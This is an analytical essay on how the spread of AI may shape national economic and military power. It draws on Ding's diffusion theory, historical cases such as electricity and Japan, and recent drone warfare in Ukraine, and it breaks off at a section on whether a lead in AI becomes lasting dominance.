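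Willingness to change is harder to supply than know-how. *AI delegation is a management choice, not a capability test* (Buteau) summarises a Harvard Business School study of 199 start-up founders, which found that how much they handed over to AI depended as much on their willingness to delegate as on what they thought it could do. The World Bank reports that veteran employees at a Colombian bank resisted AI tools when the bank introduced them.

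The carmaker also has to trust the firm. It will probably want to inspect the plant and begin with a small order, because a badly made cover can stop an airbag from opening. It may give less weight to polished documents once every bidder can produce them with AI.

### What agents change

The AI adviser in Kenya gave tips and left the work to the owner. An agent able to finish tasks that take a person a day or more could do much of that work itself, such as writing to forty suppliers, comparing their quotations, filling in customs forms and setting up accounts. The owner would need less skill to carry out advice, but would still have to choose a goal and notice when the result was wrong. Judging a result is often easier than judging a plan, so agents may help weaker owners more than the adviser did.

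Agents can also relieve a bottleneck, as automated reviewers did at the company that He and colleagues studied. Results in this field therefore date quickly. An experiment with the tools of early 2025 found that experienced developers worked 19 percent slower with AI. But the software studies cover agents up to the spring of 2026, and much of the gain was still lost before it reached users. Better agents should reduce the need for human reviewers sooner than they reduce the need for machines, nearby suppliers or a customer's trust.

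### From one firm to a country

A trial usually measures how much time or money AI saves its users. A country's gain also depends on how many people use AI and for how much of their work. The time saved may also differ between countries. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend*, found that workers in developing countries do substantially fewer non-routine analytical tasks, the kind that generative AI is best at, even within the same occupations.

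Trials also give AI to some firms and withhold it from their competitors. A restaurant that earns 15 percent more after good advice may be taking customers from the one across the road, in which case the country gains little or nothing. The same may be true of the app marketplaces, where new apps multiplied but their total use did not increase.

The biggest gap in these trials is that none followed firms long enough to see a country start making things it had not made before, which is the subject of complexity research. None compared the effect of the same tool in countries at different levels of economic complexity, either. A proper test would give the same agent to similar firms in perhaps twenty countries and follow them for several years.

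Trials can also miss losses abroad. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) contrasts maize farmers in Kenya, who got chatbot advice that government officers could give only occasionally, with customer service in India, where AI took over tasks that workers were already doing. When a model makes know-how easy to get, countries that depend on selling it can lose, however skilled their workers are.

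## What earlier technologies show about invention, spread and power

AI trials last months, but countries overtake one another over decades, so evidence on whether absorbing a technology changes a country's standing has to come from history. Ding studied three past contests for economic leadership in his 2021 doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, and extended the work in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

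### Two accounts of economic leadership

Ding argues against an older view that power goes to the country that dominates innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, which political scientists call leading sectors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of this view, that great powers achieved dominance through a near-monopoly on innovation in these sectors.

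Ding's alternative starts from general-purpose technologies. Each sector has to find its own uses for such a technology and reorganise around it, so productivity rises slowly at first and then in many sectors at once. The country that gets through this process first gains most, even if it did not invent the technology. It most needs people who can fit the technology to a particular trade, so Ding puts most weight on schools and courses that train many ordinary engineers, and on links between universities and firms.

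In ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, an interview from a Brussels think tank, Ding names four differences between the accounts.

| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | Often decades later |
| What gives a country its lead | Innovating first | Spreading the technology fastest at home |
| Where productivity rises | In one or two industries | In many sectors |
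| What governments should do | Train elite scientists and protect secrets | Train many ordinary engineers |

Electricity shows why the gains from a new technology come late. Factories used to have one steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. The first owners to buy electric motors used each one to drive a group of machines and changed little else. The large gains came after owners gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit. In the United States, about four decades passed between the introduction of the dynamo and a broad rise in productivity.

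An economy's productivity growth is roughly the growth in each sector, weighted by the sector's share of output:

g = Σ s_i · g_i

Suppose a leading industry makes up 5 percent of the economy and its productivity grows by 8 percent a year, which adds 0.4 points to national growth. Suppose also that a general-purpose technology adds 1 point to growth in every sector that has reorganised around it. The technology adds only 0.1 points to national growth when those sectors make up 10 percent of the economy, but 0.7 points when they make up 70 percent. With these made-up numbers, the leading industry adds more until the reorganised sectors reach 40 percent of the economy, so an observer in the early years could easily misjudge which country will grow faster in the long run.

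### Three contests and the Soviet Union

According to the leading-sector account, Britain led France and the Netherlands in the First Industrial Revolution because of cotton textiles, the fast-growing new industry of the time. If so, growth should have come early and mostly from cotton. Ding argues that it came later and from many industries, as iron machinery gradually spread. He thinks famous inventors such as James Watt mattered less than the large number of competent British mechanics, many of whom learned at evening lectures and mechanics' institutes. Trade associations also connected these engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs, according to Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews of the book with Ding's reply.

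A common rival explanation is that Britain had cheap coal. Ding answers that the Netherlands could also get coal cheaply by the time iron machinery took off. This is good reason to doubt that cheap coal was enough by itself, but Britain may still have needed it.

The two accounts predict different winners for the second contest, which ran from about 1870 to 1913. Germany dominated chemicals, the most science-based industry of the period, and led the world in synthetic dyes. American students went there for doctorates in chemistry. On the leading-sector account, Germany should have become the new economic leader. But Germany never passed Britain in productivity, while the United States did.

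Ding credits interchangeable manufacture, the making of parts so uniform that any copy fits any machine of the same type. American firms used it for sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. Universities founded with federal land grants trained mechanical engineers across the country, well beyond the elite schools. Even in chemistry, the United States contributed a discipline more than an industry. Schools such as MIT taught general processes like crystallisation, and their graduates applied them to petroleum and food preservation as well as dyes.

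Japan's challenge to the United States is the third contest. Japanese firms won much of the world market in consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and a poll in the late 1980s found that more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union. Japan reached about 90 percent of the American level of total factor productivity, then stalled in the 1990s. In a 2023 interview with ChinaTalk podcast host Schneider, Ding says computers spread more slowly through Japan's economy because it trained too few software engineers. Japan had many centres of excellence at certain universities but lacked a wider pool of institutions that could train engineers. Its university system was rigid and centralised, whereas American universities could set up computer science courses quickly. Immigrants also added to the American supply of engineers.

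This case fits Ding's theory well, but Japan's stagnation has many possible causes. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy played a part, and Japanese share and land prices had collapsed at the start of the decade.

The Soviet Union is a simpler example of a country that invented well but spread its inventions badly. It trained huge numbers of scientists and engineers, spent heavily on research, and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Ding cites a 1969 CIA assessment that the Soviet economy lacked the processes that spread new technology quickly elsewhere. Central planning could carry out a single mission but did not get computers into ordinary enterprises. Planning also damaged the economy in other ways, so poor diffusion cannot explain the whole Soviet decline.

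### What the cases can establish

Drezner, who had summarised the older account, agreed with Ding that scholars had paid too much attention to leading industries. Still, three contests are too few to separate the possible causes. The United States of 1900 had many mechanical engineers, but it also had a huge home market, plentiful resources and high immigration, and any of these could have raised its productivity.

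Another difficulty is hindsight. Ding's thesis lists iron, the steam engine and the factory system as candidate general-purpose technologies for the First Industrial Revolution, and choosing a different one could change his account. Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify such a technology in advance, though this objection is weaker for AI now that lawyers, programmers and call centres all use it. The same problem affects the choice of institutions because, as Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out, Ding infers which training systems work from which countries succeeded. Ding replies that training still serves the same function, although its form has changed from night lectures to computer science degrees. That is reasonable as history, but it gives governments little guidance about what to build.

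Causation may also run the other way, since a productive country can afford more schools and machines, and its firms create demand for engineers. Wei and Solingen also raise the possibility that technology spreads because a state already has geopolitical ambitions or is preparing for war. The American case gives Ding some support, because Congress created the land-grant college system in 1862, well before the country overtook Britain in productivity. But American industry was already growing fast by 1862.

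David Kang, another of the reviewers, thinks population explains more than diffusion. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed much higher output per person to match the American economy. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of the American output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, since a populous state spends much of its output on its own people. He adds that Japan's challenge was real, because its GDP per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total GDP at 71 percent.

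Those two percentages cannot use the same prices, because a country with half the population of the United States and 85 percent of its GDP per person would have a total GDP of a little over 40 percent of the US total. The 71 percent figure probably comes from market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong. Kang's point about Japan is therefore stronger than Ding's reply suggests. The same point limits how much power a country can gain from absorption, since a small country that absorbs AI very well may become rich without becoming a great power.

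Two statistical studies support the claim that invention matters less than people assume. Ding (2023) cites both in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee. One estimated that 93 percent of productivity growth in high-income countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. The other found that measures of how widely information about new products and processes spread tracked later productivity better than research spending and patents did. Neither shows that countries can do without research. Ding acknowledges that innovation and diffusion usually go together, and that foreign technology is hard to absorb without the tacit know-how behind it.

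The book's statistical chapter goes beyond the great powers to test whether countries with better training in software engineering computerised more. This tests the link between skills and adoption, but the evidence linking adoption to national power still comes from the historical cases.

### How long countries take to adopt a technology

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers many more countries than Ding's cases, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer technologies faster. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

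Comin and Martí Mestieri later separated when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country uses it. Two countries might get their first tractors in the same year, but one might end up with ten times as many relative to the size of its economy. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2013) found that arrival dates in poor and rich countries had moved closer together, while intensity of use had moved further apart. In the paper's model, these two trends account for 80 percent of the widening of the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

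In the terms used for AI, access and adoption have tended to converge, but depth of use has not. A similar split seems to exist within countries. Ding cites 2015 research by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, who found that new technologies were reaching each country's leading firms sooner, while the gap between those firms and the rest of their economies was growing.

A shorter lag does not guarantee a smaller gap, either. If a country always uses technology that is L years old, and the frontier improves at a rate g, the country's level relative to the frontier is

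A/F = e^(−gL)

If the frontier improves at a continuously compounded rate of 2 percent a year, a country that lags by 45 years is at 41 percent of the frontier. At 50 percent a year, a lag of 1.8 years puts a country at the same 41 percent.

### Whether AI will spread faster

Ding dates the current AI era from 2012, when a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and made deep learning the dominant method. Reasoning from that date and the record of earlier technologies, he told ECIPE that he did not expect AI to have a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts it first. If AI's main gains lag by four decades, as electricity's did, they would come around 2050.

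Software might spread much faster than electric motors. Teddy Collins, a former DeepMind employee who co-hosted Schneider's interview, pointed out that another copy of a program costs almost nothing, and that a few companies' platforms account for much of the software people use. A few experts at those companies could reach nearly everyone, so a country would need fewer engineers of its own. Ding conceded that a prediction of several decades might be out of date for software. But he said studies had found only a slight fall in diffusion times, and computers had taken decades to measurably raise productivity.

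He suggested measuring a technology's spread from the year it reaches 1 percent of users in an early sector to the year it reaches 50 percent in the median sector. By a rough version of this test, AI is spreading quickly. AI use among EU firms rose from 13.5 to 20 percent in the year to 2025. If growth follows the usual S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users rises by the same factor each year, half of these firms will use AI by about 2028, 16 years after AlexNet.

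Those figures measure only the breadth of adoption, though, and a firm that has bought a few chatbot subscriptions is at about the stage of the factory that ran groups of old machines from one electric motor. Reorganisation is slow, and it may not have become any easier. Fredrik Erixon, who interviewed Ding for ECIPE, argued that sectors such as health care now involve far more specialised training than they once did, and that a new technology makes some of that training obsolete. People with a stake in the old skills resist. Schneider gives the example of steel. According to the historian Elting Morison, ironmakers could have adopted it in 1857 but took decades, partly because it threatened the customs and hierarchies of their trade.

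The most serious challenge to the historical comparison is that AI may supply the engineering skill that Ding considers scarce. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, but AI agents already do part of the work of the ordinary software engineers he counts. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be unique in this way. If it is, better models would speed up their own spread, and a country's number of engineers would predict less each year about how well it adopts AI. So far, agents have increased the amount of code much more than the number of finished products, which suggests that the other steps in making a product still take time. The comparison with electricity therefore seems a better guide to firms that must change equipment, staff and suppliers than to firms whose work is mostly on a screen.

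### China's diffusion deficit

Ding's most disputed conclusion, which he argued in the 2023 testimony, is that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it innovates well but spreads technology poorly. He sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations ranking, into those that measure innovation, such as the research spending of a country's top three firms, and those that measure diffusion, such as links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world ranks within each set.

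| Indicator | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average world rank, innovation | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank, diffusion | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| World rank, access to and use of information technology | 2017 | 83 | 16 |
| Firms using cloud computing | 2018 | Less than half the US rate | Over 85 percent |
| Universities that meet a minimum standard in AI | 2020–2021 | 29 | 159 |
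| AI papers by company and university researchers together | 2015–2019 | Less than half the US number | Most in the world |

China's average rank is 33 places lower on diffusion than on innovation. By this measure the United States also has a diffusion deficit, of 15 places. Income probably explains part of the difference, because poorer countries tend to have less of the equipment that such indices count.

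The university figures are a weak measure of the supply of ordinary engineers. A university meets the standard if one of its researchers has published one paper at a leading AI conference, which is evidence of research but little evidence of how many competent graduates it produces. The count also depends on the details of how it is done. In the interview with Schneider, Ding gave figures of about 100 for China and 400 for the United States.

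Some later evidence counts against Ding's view. His testimony, citing Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020, listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. By 2023, however, China had about 1.6 times as many robots per manufacturing worker as the United States. Kang also points out, using a figure from Ding's book, that productivity gains accounted for 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China absorbs technology badly. But much of that gain may have come from market reforms and from farmers moving to factories, neither of which requires spreading a new general-purpose technology.

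Ding defended the thesis after DeepSeek's models became popular. In an April 2025 interview, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), he said it was too early to judge how well China would adopt AI at scale, and that many Chinese companies still did not use cloud computing. He told ECIPE that hospitals announcing they had integrated DeepSeek were often seeking publicity. Usage estimates for China are too unreliable to settle the matter. China's deficit now looks doubtful in manufacturing but more plausible among small firms and in services, where good recent data are scarce.

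### Ding's measures beside the ECI

Ding's measures and the Economic Complexity Index (ECI) are both meant to capture know-how, but they would probably have predicted different winners. Except for the 2022 ranks, the ECI column below is inferred from what each country was known to export.

| Contest | Ding's measures favour | The ECI would favour | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the Netherlands in the First Industrial Revolution | Britain | Britain, since few others could export machine-made cloth | Britain led |
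| Germany and the United States, 1870–1913 | United States | Germany, for its dyes | United States led |
| Japan and the United States in the 1980s | United States | Japan, for its electronics and cars | Japan stalled |
| China and the United States today | United States | Neither clearly (18th and 14th in 2022) | Undecided |

The American case best shows the reason for the difference. In the late nineteenth century, the United States exported large amounts of raw cotton and grain, which many countries could grow, while its factories were adopting new methods to make goods for the home market. An index built from exports would have missed much of this change in the factories. It would also miss an American shop that began tracking its stock by computer in 1990.

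This comparison is a little unfair to the ECI, whose designers tested it on growth across many countries, not on which of two leading powers would win. It also predicts growth only when income is taken into account, and Japan was already rich by the 1980s. The gaps at the top are also small. Japan and Singapore, first and fifth in 2024, are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart, or roughly half a percentage point of growth a year by the *Atlas* estimate.

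The two approaches give forecasts for China that can be checked against later data. Harvard's projections put China near the top for growth to 2034, while Ding expects weak diffusion to make its rise hard to sustain. Both could be partly right if China grows faster than the United States without reaching its level of productivity. Ding expects the diffusion deficit to matter most in services and small firms, which export data barely cover, so fast growth that extended to them would be evidence against his view.

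## Evidence on military adoption

A country could spread AI through its small firms and services and still fail to use it in its armed forces. Companies lose customers if they ignore a useful technology that their competitors adopt, while an army has no competitors at home and may go decades without a war. But a government can order its army to change and pay for equipment that would never make a profit. The evidence suggests that military strength depends on domestic industry much more for the most advanced weapons than for cheap weapons or software.

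### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains how military innovations spread by their financial and organisational requirements. The financial requirement depends on how much each unit costs and whether commercial firms already make the underlying technology. The organisational requirement depends on how far an armed force must change its idea of its main task, or the status of its elites, such as fighter pilots. Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*.

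Only rich and powerful states have bought large aircraft carriers, because of their cost. Adoption also depends on organisation. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and direct large forces quickly. It held an advantage until others reorganised too.

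A state can also have the money and still lose its lead. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was the world's best at using battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields.

In the theory, rich states keep their advantage when an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits. When it is cheap but disruptive, newer or smaller forces can overtake established ones. When it is both expensive and disruptive, few states copy it, and the rest look for substitutes such as alliances.

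AI does not fit any of these cases exactly. Training a powerful model takes a great deal of compute, but copying a finished one costs almost nothing. How much an organisation has to change depends on the use. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which analyses drone video, took over tedious work and threatened nobody's career. The X-47B, a drone that could land on a carrier by itself, was more disruptive, and the US military did not fund its production. Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly if it stayed close to commercial AI, and to favour the first adopters if it came mostly from secret military research. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz leaned towards expecting a quick spread, arguing that AI's many uses would limit the advantage of adopting it first in most areas.

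The theory's weak point is that an organisation's capacity for change is hard to measure before the organisation changes. Horowitz acknowledges that this risks making explanations based on military culture circular. When he applied the theory to terrorist groups, he used a group's age to measure its flexibility, but critics argued that its size would be a better measure.

### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

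*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019) makes the argument closest to a military version of economic complexity. The ECI scores the complexity of a country, whereas the paper considers the complexity of a weapon. This depends on how many parts the weapon has, how sophisticated they are, and how harsh the conditions are in which it must work.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of pairs of parts that might interfere with each other grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, so 500 parts make about 125,000 pairs and 300,000 parts make 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. More parts also make a failure more likely. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a flight, and any failure grounds the aircraft, the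 chance of being grounded is 0.05 percent with 500 parts and 26 percent with 300,000.

Gilli and Gilli infer that copying has become harder because a copier needs far more absorptive capacity than it once did, and because more of the inventor's know-how is tacit, spread among thousands of people who each know a small part. The United States has had trouble reproducing even its own work. When it needed more of a material for its nuclear warheads, few records had survived and most of the experts had left. Recovering the process took about ten years and more than $90 million.

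Their most important claim for economic complexity is that civilian know-how no longer carries over to weapons. During the First World War, carmakers could switch to making aircraft using the same machine tools and many of the same skills. Modern fighters need laboratories, test facilities and experience that no civilian firm has a reason to acquire. Japan was a leader in high technology in the 1980s and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. But its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on, and cost at least twice as much. Japan now ranks first on the Economic Complexity Index, so even the know-how of the world's most complex economy may not be enough to make competitive weapons.

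The main evidence comes from two attempts to match a rival's weapon. In 1906, Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, although its navy had ignored early reports of the design. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets were about equally accurate, with 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German ones hitting. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, with help that Germany never had. It could hire foreign engineers and buy foreign engines, and its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth aircraft. It also spent some $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015. Yet Gilli and Gilli judged that the resulting J-20, after twenty years of work, was inferior to the American F-22, and that weak engines were its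 most obvious fault.

Copying also saved little money. Estimates put the J-20 at $100–120 million and the F-22 at about $143 million. Gilli and Gilli put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, but at these prices it would be 16 to 30 percent.

The comparison is seriously flawed because Germany before 1914 was nearly as rich as Britain and led the world in chemicals, while China in the late 1990s had an income per person around a tenth of the American level. China's slow progress may therefore be due as much to its low starting point as to the complexity of fighters. Gilli and Gilli consider China the easier case because it grew faster and had more access to foreign technology, but fast growth from a low base does not give a country experienced engineers at the start.

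Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) replied to the article in the same journal, in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers*. Gady (2019), in *Why China Can’t Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, interviewed the two brothers about other objections. The most common was that a state with enough political will can master any technology. Mauro Gilli answered that China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s, and that political will cannot shorten the time it takes to gain experience. Gady also asked whether cheap missiles might make expensive ships a poor investment. Gilli replied that China was also building carriers and fighters, which suggests that it does not consider missiles sufficient.

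Events since 2019 have weakened the example more than the theory. China has built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s, and has fitted many of them with Chinese engines. This does not prove that the J-20 is as good as the F-22, and the work took more than two decades, as the theory would predict. But a country that copies slowly can eventually catch up if it has a large industrial base.

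Better AI could also weaken the argument. Gilli and Gilli blamed software for most of the delays in advanced weapons and thought AI could only complement human intuition. AI agents could now help a latecomer with the code, but help with engines would come much later, because engineers still have to build them, run them and take them apart.

### Lessons from electricity

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) extend Ding's theory of economic leadership to war. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes military power slowly, through many modest uses, and also indirectly, by increasing what a country's factories can produce. Under their industrial dependency hypothesis, the benefits go mainly to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology.

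Electricity is a historical test case for military adoption. In the late nineteenth century, writers expected it to produce rays that would destroy whole armies. Instead it gave navies searchlights, better aim and, most importantly, radio. Even experts missed radio's importance. In 1904 Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who had spent years promoting electrical equipment, wrote that it had no military use. Electricity had an equally large indirect effect through industry. Britain had 154 military aircraft in 1914, and by the end of the war its increasingly electrified factories were making 30,000 a year.

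Most military uses of radio took decades to arrive. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but Britain's navy had only a patchy radio network in 1914, and Germany did not fully equip its air force with radios until 1938. Some of the delay was organisational, as Horowitz's theory predicts. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio because captains did not want orders from shore.

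The comparison of Britain and Russia tests the hypothesis more directly. Russia's army promoted electricity heavily by sponsoring research, training scientists and buying more electric power than anyone else in the country. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical firms, and it imported essential components. When war cut off the imports in 1914, Russian factories could not replace them. At the Battle of Tannenberg, one of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders sent by radio. The Germans took 100,000 Russian prisoners.

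Russia was poorer than Britain, which could itself explain its larger gap in electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists and not a broad industry. Russia had 18 modern submarines before the war, and the best of them matched foreign rivals. Its gap in electricity therefore seems to come more from its weak electrical industry than from poverty or a conservative army. This is a clever control, but it rests on one comparison in one country. Russian submarines also relied on German engines, so they were not entirely independent of the industrial base.

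Ding and Dafoe disagree that commercial AI will spread quickly and narrow the gap between armies. The disagreement is partly about what counts as adoption, since buying one dynamo barely changes how an army works. They expected AI's main military effects by around the 2050s. Like Ding's economic forecast, that estimate could prove too late if AI does the work of the engineers an army lacks.

### Drones and the factories behind them

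Ukraine is the strongest counterexample to the view that only rich, complex economies can adopt new weapons. Its income per person is roughly $5,000, and it exports mostly grain, metals and other simple goods. Officials reported that it made about two million drones in 2024, and that year it created a separate branch of its armed forces to use them. Most of these drones had human pilots. AI played a smaller role, mainly helping analysts search video and other reports, though some aircraft could complete part of a flight without a pilot's control.

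Ukraine's success with drones contradicts a forecast by Gilli and Gilli. In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli argued that talk of coming drone wars already looked "surreal", partly because drones were easy to defend against and partly because most countries lacked the networks to support them. He was right that defences would improve and that networks matter, but he had in mind drones that cost millions of dollars, while Ukraine used drones so cheap that it could afford to lose thousands of them.

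Adoption-capacity theory explains much of this, because each drone cost little, the technology was largely commercial, and the war removed the usual resistance to reorganising. Volunteers and small workshops supplied units directly. The state followed in 2023 with Brave1, which gives grants to start-ups and connects them with soldiers, and later let front-line units choose their own drones. A peacetime army could copy these institutions but would probably lack the same urgency.

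Ukraine also had more know-how than its exports suggest. It inherited aircraft and rocket factories from the Soviet Union, and before the war many of its programmers worked for foreign clients. Goods exports barely reflect the programmers' skills, for the same reason they understate Australia's know-how.

The industrial base behind Ukraine's drones was largely abroad. Makers bought most of their motors, batteries and electronics from China, which also supplied Russia. After China tightened its export controls on drones and their parts in 2023 and 2024, Ukrainian firms began making more components at home. This supports Ding and Dafoe's argument more than it first seems to, because civilian industry in the technology mattered a great deal, even though open trade meant it did not have to be Ukraine's own. Russia's experience in 1914 shows the danger of depending on another country's industry.

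The war also shows that a cheap system may give little lasting advantage. Russia bought long-range drones from Iran in 2022 and soon made them in large numbers at home. With its larger economy, Russia could afford more of almost anything both sides knew how to make. Ukraine's quick adoption helped it survive against a stronger enemy but did not give it a decisive lead.

Turkey took a more deliberate route, building up its own arms firms over two decades. Its Bayraktar TB2 drone, which Azerbaijan used against Armenia in 2020, has been sold to more than thirty countries. When Canada blocked exports of the drone's camera system that year, Turkish firms replaced it with one of their own. This is how absorptive capacity should work, with local industry able to make a replacement when a foreign seller withdraws. Yet Turkey's AI preparedness score is lower than its economic complexity would predict,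 which suggests that such scores are a poor guide to this kind of military adoption.

If wars use up cheap systems by the million, China should have the advantage because it has the deepest manufacturing base. It leads in industrial robots and makes most of the world's small civilian drones. The United States has struggled to produce such systems in large numbers. Its Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but press reports at the end of that time put deliveries in the hundreds.

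### Software, intelligence and command

To analyse images, translate intercepted messages, plan supplies or defend its networks, an army needs a capable model, computers, data and people who will act on the results, but not a large factory. Open-weight models make access easier in some respects. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted an early version of Llama, from the US company Meta, for military use. However, developers restrict their strongest models for cyber work, so access still matters there.

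Israel has long treated AI as a way to make up for its small population. Horowitz's 2018 article describes Israeli projects to predict rocket launches and analyse video. Israel's armed forces have close ties to its software industry because many founders of technology firms served in military intelligence. Even so, Israel's sensors and analysts failed to prevent the Hamas attack of October 2023. Officers had seen warning signs, but neither software nor analysts can help if commanders dismiss their findings.

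During the war in Gaza that followed, the army used software to suggest targets much faster than analysts could. Intelligence officers told the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine in 2024 that they sometimes spent only seconds reviewing a suggestion, an account the army disputed. If the officers were right, human review had become the bottleneck, as it had at the software company whose developers doubled their output. Poor review of targets can lead to civilian deaths, and generating targets faster does not by itself make an army more capable.

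Even Israel depends on foreign suppliers. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after the press reported that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Similarly, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. Neither country could have quickly built a complete replacement.

China's armed forces have aimed for what they call "intelligentised" warfare since at least 2019. In 2024 they dissolved the Strategic Support Force, a branch created less than nine years earlier to run space, cyber and information operations, and split its work among new units. Frequent reorganisation can mean that a military is willing to change, but also that it has not yet found a structure that works.

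Chinese analysts see many obstacles to military use of AI. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles on the subject. He found concerns about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing, and systems that commanders might not understand or trust. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data of its own. The analysts may exaggerate these problems to win research money, but better chips would solve few of them.

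Several obstacles resemble those Ding finds in Chinese business, described in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024). If Ding and Dafoe are right, slow adoption in China's service industries should hold back its military software more than its drones, because the drones depend on its factories.

The United States has the best access to models and the largest military budget, so its main difficulty should be organisation. The Pentagon is responding with a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. The command is meant to advance autonomous and robotic systems across all the services (Trevithick 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational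 change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

In Horowitz's terms, a separate command gives drone specialists a path to high rank outside the fighter squadrons. It could also let the older services treat autonomy as the new command's job. The Pentagon wants the command to start work by October 2027, but Congress must approve it first (Weeks 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months after the speech, officials were still setting the first deadlines (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

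*The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* (Tucker, 2026) points out that the command will have earlier work to build on. Project Maven began in 2017 and has grown into a system that many American headquarters use. NATO bought a version in 2025, giving its headquarters access to software that most member states could not have built. Buying from an ally is probably the quickest way for a middle power to get such software, but it makes the buyer dependent on the seller.

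### Whether complexity predicts military strength

No published study seems to have tested the ECI against military capability. The closest evidence is Michael Beckley's finding, cited by Ding and Dafoe, that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively in hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987. Productive economies are usually complex too, but Beckley did not measure complexity, and all of those wars came before modern AI.

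The Military Technology and Capability score from the Institute for Economics & Peace, a research group, allows a rough comparison between countries by adjusting the number of weapons for their quality. Vision of Humanity's *New methodology ranks military might* puts the United States first, with up to three times China's score, and Russia a close third. Spending alone could explain the American lead over China. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States spent $997 billion on its armed forces in 2024, 3.2 times China's $314 billion. Russia spent less than half as much as China, but it inherited a large Soviet arsenal. Japan, the most complex economy, is not among the top three because it chose for decades to spend little on defence.

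A fair test would ask whether complex economies get more strength from the same money:

ln K = α + β · ECI + γ · ln S + δ · ln Y + ε

K is military capability, S is spending on the armed forces over perhaps twenty years, and Y is income per person. A positive β would mean that complexity helps beyond what wealth and spending explain. The researcher would need to treat imported weapons separately. Saudi Arabia flies advanced American fighters, and the United Arab Emirates, which ranks first in the world for AI use, buys most of its advanced weapons abroad. Complexity should therefore be a better predictor of which countries can make advanced weapons than of which countries own them.

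Capability is also hard to measure without a war. A score based on equipment would have put Ukraine far behind Russia in 2022 and missed most of what Ukraine then did with commercial parts and software. Researchers could instead measure how quickly armed forces bring a new system into general use, as Ding and Dafoe did for radio. They keep many adoption dates secret, so the data would be best for drones and other equipment that appears in public, and worst for intelligence and cyber work.

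## Models of whether a lead becomes lasting dominance

Britain and the United States each led the world economy for decades, but rivals eventually caught up with Britain and came close to the United States. A lead in AI might last longer if AI can eventually do most human work, because a country could then spend its output on making more AI workers. Economists study this possibility with models because there is no past case to study, and the results depend mostly on how fast followers can copy a leader.

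### Growth that speeds up

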